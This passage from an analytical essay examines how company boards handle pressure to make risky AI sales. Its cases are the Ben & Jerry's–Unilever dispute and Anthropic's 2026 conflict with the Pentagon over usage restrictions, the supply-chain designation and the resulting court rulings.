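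That policy concerned development, where companies can at least see what their rivals have released. In a sales dispute, the claim about rivals usually comes from the executive who wants the deal. The directors should ask which rival the executive means, how good its model is and how soon it could deliver. A refusal that leaves the ministry with a weaker model, or makes it wait a year, still does some good. The directors should also consider that a rival's board may be hearing the same claim about their own company.

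### How Unilever got round Ben & Jerry's

Unilever had agreed to an independent board at Ben & Jerry's and filled only two of its eleven seats. The board could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways it reasonably thought would damage the brand's integrity. But Unilever kept control of finance and operations and appointed the chief executive.

Unilever and the independent directors kept their arguments private for two decades after the takeover, and the directors sometimes won. They say Unilever dropped a plan to close a factory in Vermont in 2008 because they objected.

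Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had held the Ben & Jerry's licence for Israel since the late 1980s, and he also sold the ice cream in Israeli settlements in occupied territory. In July 2020 the Ben & Jerry's board told management to plan an end to the settlement sales, but Zinger continued them. Fried and Reiter think he had little choice, because Israeli law forbids companies from discriminating between customers by location.

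On 19 July 2021, over Unilever's objections, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive added a promise that the brand would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement", but the independent directors told NBC that this was not their position.

Unilever came under pressure from several directions. New York State's pension fund, which held $111 million of its shares, was among those that decided to sell. Zinger sued. Nelson Peltz, an activist investor whose fund was buying Unilever shares, advised Unilever's chief executive to end the boycott and later joined the company's board. In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by transferring the Israeli business to him, along with rights to the brand's Hebrew and Arabic names. He had previously needed Ben & Jerry's consent to renew his licence, but the transfer let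 him sell in Israel and the settlements indefinitely.

The independent directors went to court on 5 July, after the transfer had closed. Their merger agreement with Unilever said that a breach would cause irreparable damage, which is the usual ground for an injunction, but they failed to get one. The settlement that December included $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups and a promise to buy Palestinian almonds, but Zinger kept the business.

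In 2025 Unilever moved its ice-cream brands into a separate company, Magnum. Magnum imposed a nine-year term limit that disqualified the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two colleagues. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court to let them challenge the changes.

This case supports the fourth premise well but the first only weakly. The independent directors had no obligation to Unilever's investors and never gave way to them. The pressure fell on Unilever, which bypassed the directors. The directors also weakened their own position by suing over the transfer only after it was complete.

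### Should anyone be able to remove the guardians?

Fried and Reiter draw another lesson from both cases, that the guardians did too much. They argue that it is hard to reward anyone for pursuing an open-ended goal such as benefiting humanity, because a company can tie an executive's pay to profit but has no comparable measure for a mission. If guardians also choose their own successors and investors can't remove them, they become "agents without principals" who may both harm investors and defeat their own mission.

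Fried and Reiter argue that the boards of both Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI gave way to commercial pressure. Ben & Jerry's directors wanted to end certain sales and instead made them permanent. OpenAI's directors thought Altman could not be trusted, but he stayed and most of them left. Sutskever and Murati, who had reputations for caution, later founded competing companies, neither of which adopted guardians, according to Gioino. Fried and Reiter therefore prefer Anthropic's arrangement, in which investors can override the guardians, because this gives the guardians a reason to be careful. They call the override a kill switch and doubt that investors would use it when humanity was really at risk.

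The standard criticism of such guardians, by contrast, is that they will do too little because the company needs money, partners and staff. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024), which appeared before Fried and Reiter's paper, differs from it on the Ben & Jerry's dispute. It blames a parent company that nobody could keep in check, which implies that the independent directors had too little power, and it calls for legal duties to protect subsidiaries with a social mission.

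The events fit this second reading at least as well. Both boards' decisions backfired because others could undo them. Letting investors override the guardians might have prevented both fights, but mainly by discouraging the guardians from acting at all. Fried and Reiter accept that such an override weakens guardians' ability to protect the public.

Without any guardians, Zinger would probably have kept selling under his licence, and Altman would have kept his job. The guardians made some things worse, particularly if OpenAI lost cautious researchers as a result, but they mostly failed to change what would have happened anyway.

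The harm to investors is also hard to measure. Fried and Reiter put the fall in Unilever's market value at almost $10 billion over a very short period that also included disappointing financial results. Gioino puts it at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. Neither figure isolates the effect of the boycott. Fried and Reiter disclose that Fried gave expert evidence in a private arbitration linked to one of these disputes.

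Still, the paper contains a useful warning for a board about to refuse the ministry. Before voting, the directors should work out how the other side could respond, such as by selling through a licensee, hiring away the engineers or asking the founders to change the charter. If they can't block the most likely response, they may do better to approve the sale on strict conditions.

### Why a board might hold out

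Directors who have nothing to gain from a sale may resist commercial pressure. The independent directors at OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's, for example, defied investors at great cost to their companies. But the Israeli board minutes suggest that such directors usually go along with management, so a company should expect few refusals from them unless they also have their own source of information.

A trustee with no financial interest in the company can still appoint a director who has one. Listed companies usually pay outside directors partly in shares, and a trust can appoint people who already own some. Fried and Reiter list Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders, among the trust's four directors in April 2026. By October, both founders on the board held seats that the common stockholders filled, according to loops's analysis of the charter.

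A lone dissenter has more leverage at a listed company. If a director resigns over a disagreement about the company's policies and its executives know the reason, American securities rules require the company to disclose it within four business days. Axon's advisers, who were not directors, stopped a product by resigning. A threat to resign over the ministry's contract might persuade executives to change its terms.

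The law lets a public benefit corporation refuse a high-risk sale, which removes a common excuse for taking the money, but it is about as lenient towards directors who approve one. Fried and Reiter point out that directors could give profit a weight of only 20% and split the rest equally between the public benefit and other affected people. Directors who gave profit a weight of 80% would be almost as safe from a lawsuit.

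Restraint might also earn back the revenue it gives up. Hospitals and banks may prefer a supplier that turns away buyers of surveillance tools, and talented engineers may prefer to work for one. This gives a board a commercial reason to refuse sales that would cause a scandal, but a weaker one to refuse a secret contract, because customers can't reward a refusal they never hear about. Anthropic does not seem to expect investors to reward restraint either. Mowshowitz thought its prospectus played down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

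The last objection is that many bad sales never reach a board, so pressure on directors can't explain them. Caremark's directors did not approve the company's contracts with doctors, and OpenAI's directors had no chance to object to the test in India. Commercial pressure may still have influenced the salespeople or executives who decide whether a deal needs review, but more independent directors would not have helped.

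A company can find out which problem it has by recording, for each sale that turns out badly, whether the directors saw the contract, what management told them about it and how each of them voted. If the directors saw and approved most of the bad sales, the company needs different directors or better protection for the ones it has. If they saw hardly any, it should fix its review trigger first.

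## When the customer is a government

Investors and executives can press a board to accept a sale, but a government can sometimes make it illegal to refuse. Some governments could order the company to deliver the model even after the board has refused. The defence ministry in the example could also tell its contractors to stop using the company's products, so the company would lose other customers too. If the company does sell, secrecy laws may keep its directors from learning how the ministry uses the model. The ministry can also argue that voters chose the people who decided to buy the model, an argument that a bank or hospital can't make.

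In early 2026 the US government used, or threatened to use, most of these powers against Anthropic. The dispute is unusually well documented because the government had to give a court the internal records behind its decisions.

### What Anthropic and the Pentagon wanted

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for military users already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a human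 decision.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought Claude could not yet run autonomous weapons reliably, and that a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible kinds of monitoring that lawmakers had not anticipated. For example, an agency may be free to buy records of people's movements and purchases, but until recently it could not have hired enough analysts to read them all.

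The Pentagon answered that the law already set the limits. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts. Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Amodei, also objected to how exceptions would work. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said the military would have to call the company in real time to get one, which no commander would want to do during an attack. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in military operations beyond its usage restrictions.

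Anthropic had no technical way to enforce either restriction. It could not see the military's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. If the Pentagon had accepted the terms and then broken them, Anthropic would probably have found out only from a whistleblower or the press.

### The ultimatum and the blacklist

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and gave him three days to accept the clause. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep compromised products out of military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the threats were inconsistent, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

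Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the military up to six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred all military contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal letters were dated 3 March. No American company had ever received such a designation, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors.

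The contract was worth at most about $100 million a year, but Anthropic told the court that the punishment could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with worries about the designation. One partner switched to a competitor's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to defence.

A board considering the ministry's $2 billion would have to make a similar calculation. If the company earns $68 billion a year and a tenth of that comes from firms that also work for the ministry, refusing would mean giving up $2 billion and risking another $6.8 billion. Microsoft risked less when it cut off services to an Israeli military unit, because most of its customers don't depend on Israel's government.

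Anthropic's usefulness gave it some protection. On 4 March, the day the company received its letter, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. By April other officials were discussing how to use Mythos. Anthropic had refused two uses but still permitted a great deal of lethal work. The armed forces also kept using Claude, and relied on it heavily for targeting in their attacks on Iran, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*.

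Part of Michael's case against Anthropic was that one of its executives had asked a contractor about Claude's role in an operation abroad, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, but Michael still treated the question as a reason for distrust. This is discouraging for directors who want their own source of information about a military customer. They should get the right to ask such questions written into the contract, so that the customer expects them.

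### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two different statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk covered | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a military system | Any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
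| Why the Pentagon acted, according to the judges | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 25 September, by 2 to 1 |

Lin suspended the measures before her court on 26 March. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, declined to do the same in April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court weighed a fairly limited financial loss to one company against the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. A board that plans to refuse a government therefore shouldn't count on a court to protect the company in time.

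In her final ruling, Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process, and that Hegseth had no authority to make contractors boycott the company. She also confirmed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. Lawyers at Jones Walker explain that her judgment vacated the designation under section 3252 (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026).

Ruling on the broader statute, the D.C. Circuit majority held that a supplier can be a supply-chain risk without any bad motive, according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the opinion by the news site Bot Mutiny. Anthropic had shown that it had no remote switch for turning Claude off. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon could not keep using an old version forever. Judge Henderson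 dissented. She read the statute's word "manipulate" alongside neighbouring words such as "sabotage", and concluded that Congress had meant deception, not a contractor's open enforcement of its own terms.

The two decisions conflict only in part, because the D.C. Circuit majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute. But the judges disagreed about motive, which matters for how a company refuses. Lin's reasoning protects a company that criticises the government in public, while the D.C. Circuit's reasoning leaves a company exposed for refusing at all, even quietly.

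The exclusion under the 2018 Act remains in force. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon was about to finish replacing Claude in its classified work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The court had not answered by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would agree to a rehearing. Morse noted that the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

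If the ruling stands, it will affect other sellers too. Every major AI company trains its models to refuse some requests, and on the majority's reading that could be enough for a designation. CCIA, a technology trade association, complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors less certain of what counts as a risk. Directors who insist on keeping a model's filters in a military product would have to treat designation as a possible consequence.

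### What Anthropic's board and trust did

The public record does not appear to show what Anthropic's directors were told or how they responded. Lin's statement of the facts names Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, as the people who dealt with the Pentagon, but mentions no vote by the directors and no advice from the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The directors were very probably consulted, since Amodei is one of them and billions of dollars were at stake.

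Even a unanimous vote to refuse would be weak evidence that board oversight works, because the chief executive already wanted to refuse. Oversight matters when management wants to sell and the directors don't. The trust could not have forced a refusal by itself, since its appointees were not yet a majority of the board.

Anthropic's concessions would be a better test. The company had allowed military customers to use Claude for offensive cyber operations, and during the talks it offered to drop most of its remaining restrictions. Under the model charter clause, changes like these might well have needed five directors' votes. It would be useful to know whether Anthropic's board voted on them and whether anyone objected.

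### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. It said publicly that it too opposed mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. But it accepted the clause Anthropic had refused, and described most of the limits in terms of existing law and Pentagon policy. A few days later, after heavy criticism, it added a term against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

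OpenAI also relied on controlling how it delivered the models. They would run only in the cloud, behind safety filters that OpenAI maintained, and OpenAI employees with security clearances would be involved. These employees might notice misuse that Anthropic could not see, but they would have a weaker basis than Anthropic for objecting to a use that was dangerous but legal. Anthropic's terms would have prevented some of those uses, if the Pentagon had kept to those terms. In a leaked staff memo, Amodei reportedly called OpenAI's safety measures "safety theater", but he was not a neutral judge, since he wrote the memo on the day he lost the customer to a competitor.

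OpenAI's filters could also become a legal problem. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the defence secretary's demands or risk the same designation. A company that maintains its own filters on a military system has at least as much influence over the model's behaviour as Anthropic had.

No public account seems to show that OpenAI's board or the SSC reviewed the agreement before OpenAI signed it. The SSC had good reason to ask for a review, because this was a new deployment for a military customer. If it did review the terms, disclosing that would do OpenAI little harm and would provide some of the first evidence that the committee reviews sales.

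### Orders to supply and orders to stop

Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided whether the Act could have forced Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. The 1950 Act lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and to fill them before other work. Wilfully refusing a valid order is a crime. A charter clause would not excuse a refusal, because a company's internal rules cannot override a federal statute. Directors who objected to an order could only vote to challenge it in court.

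The regulations under the Act let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something it doesn't supply. A company could reasonably argue that its usage restrictions are regular terms, and that a model without filters is a product it has never sold. The government would reply that it is ordering the same model and declining some of the conditions. The company's position would be much stronger if it had applied the restrictions to every customer, because each exception its board approves for one armed force makes it harder to tell the next that the company doesn't supply an unfiltered model.

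The government has also used the opposite power. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026). A June executive order had described a voluntary system for giving officials early access to new models and disclaimed any licence requirement, but the Lawfare analysis concluded that the result was a licensing system in practice. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

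For those nineteen days, no vote by Anthropic's directors could have put the two models back on sale. A company can add to its government's restrictions on sales but can't lift them. A government order to stop sales can also interrupt contracts the board has already approved, including those with hospitals or network defenders who depend on the model. Sellers therefore need a contract term that excuses them when an official order stops supply.

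The same power gives a government leverage in unrelated negotiations. If the ministry's offer arrives while the company is waiting for permission to sell its next model abroad, the directors can see the connection without anyone making a threat. Governments would have this leverage even if the June order had nothing to do with the Pentagon dispute.

### Whether a company should overrule a government

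Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and wrote that the president and the American people should decide, "not unelected tech executives". The serious argument behind this is that voters can remove a president and legislators can change a surveillance law they think is too loose, but neither can remove an AI company's directors. On this view, a company that dislikes a lawful practice should lobby against it like anyone else.

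Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) makes a more moderate version of the case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier of vital military technology keeping control over its lawful uses after the sale.

Anthropic's argument also starts from the right to decline a deal. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that the company's lawyer told the appeals judges that if Claude didn't meet the government's needs, the government could choose not to buy it. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. When a company refuses a sale, the government can still buy elsewhere, build its own model, or ask Congress for a law requiring the company to sell.

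Both sides therefore accept that a company may refuse to sell and that a government may stop buying. They disagree about whether a company may sell with conditions, and whether a government may do more than stop buying. The answer to the first question depends largely on the type of condition. If the company states a ban before signing, the buyer knows what it is getting. But if the buyer must ask permission during an operation, it can't know the answer when it plans, and it is fair to call that a veto.

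Anthropic seems to have the better argument on the second point. A company's right to decline is worth little if the government may then cut it off from unrelated customers. The D.C. Circuit's majority thought a clean break was reasonable because the Pentagon would otherwise have had to examine every contractor's use of Claude. That reasoning justifies removing Claude from military work, but not Hegseth's original ban on all commercial dealings.

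The case for refusing a sale is strongest where the law doesn't yet account for the technology. If a surveillance programme is lawful only because no legislator imagined that a machine could read everyone's records, its legality doesn't show that voters approved it. A refusal gives the legislature time to consider whether to allow the programme. However, legislators may have left the gap on purpose, and directors are no better placed than anyone else to guess whether they did. This objection is less convincing when the programme is secret, since voters can't approve of something they have never heard of.

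Objections based on a product's reliability raise fewer problems of legitimacy than objections to a government's policy, because a manufacturer usually knows its product's failures better than the buyer does. Lin's March *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, however, describes the Pentagon as insisting that it, not a private company, must decide which functions are safe for its AI tools. Amodei's doubts about autonomous weapons were mainly about reliability, while his objection to surveillance was closer to a political judgment.

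Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. If so, Anthropic's refusal only delayed the Pentagon, by about the seven months it needed to move its classified work elsewhere. Had Claude been the only capable model, the refusal would have blocked a lawful policy, and the complaint about unelected executives would have been much stronger. This is a difficulty for anyone who hopes that company boards will restrain governments, because a refusal is easiest to defend when the government can buy from someone else, which is also when it has the least effect.

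### The ministry's offer, from a democracy and from a dictatorship

If the defence ministry belongs to a democracy, then under Thayer's argument the directors can accept its terms or refuse the sale, but can't add conditions of their own. Under Anthropic's argument, they could also make a counter-offer. The directors would do best to treat the two parts of the request separately.

On weapons, the directors should ask their safety staff whether the model works reliably enough without its filters, and refuse if it doesn't. On surveillance, they should find out who would stop the ministry if it went too far. If judges must approve the monitoring and a parliamentary committee can inspect secret programmes, a private company has much less reason to add its own ban. The contract could let an independent government inspector see the usage records, which the ministry may accept more readily than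 visits from the seller's staff. If no law covers what the ministry plans to do, the directors should keep the surveillance restrictions, explain why in writing, and offer to help the ministry find another supplier.

Directors may have to decide quickly, as when Hegseth allowed three days. Under the model clause, a board that can't meet by the deadline has refused by default, and the government could punish the company for a decision its directors never discussed. A board with government customers should agree in advance which terms it will not give up.

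If the same request comes from a state without free elections, a promise to use the model only for lawful purposes is worth almost nothing, because the rulers can make any use lawful. The argument from democratic authority also no longer applies. Refusing probably also does the company less harm, since a foreign government can close its own market but usually can't interfere with the company's sales at home. Often the company's own government would forbid the sale anyway.

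The decision is harder if the authoritarian state is an ally and the company's own government wants the sale. Officials can say that foreign policy belongs to elected leaders, and they have all the same means of pressure as in the first case. But an export licence permits a sale without requiring it, so directors who refuse are not overriding any law. Voters at home also can't speak for the ally's dissidents, who would bear most of the risk and have no vote in either country.

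Elections alone are not a sufficient test of a government customer, since several of the governments accused of misusing NSO's Pegasus spyware were elected. Directors would learn more by asking whether a journalist whom the government had spied on could find out, sue and win.
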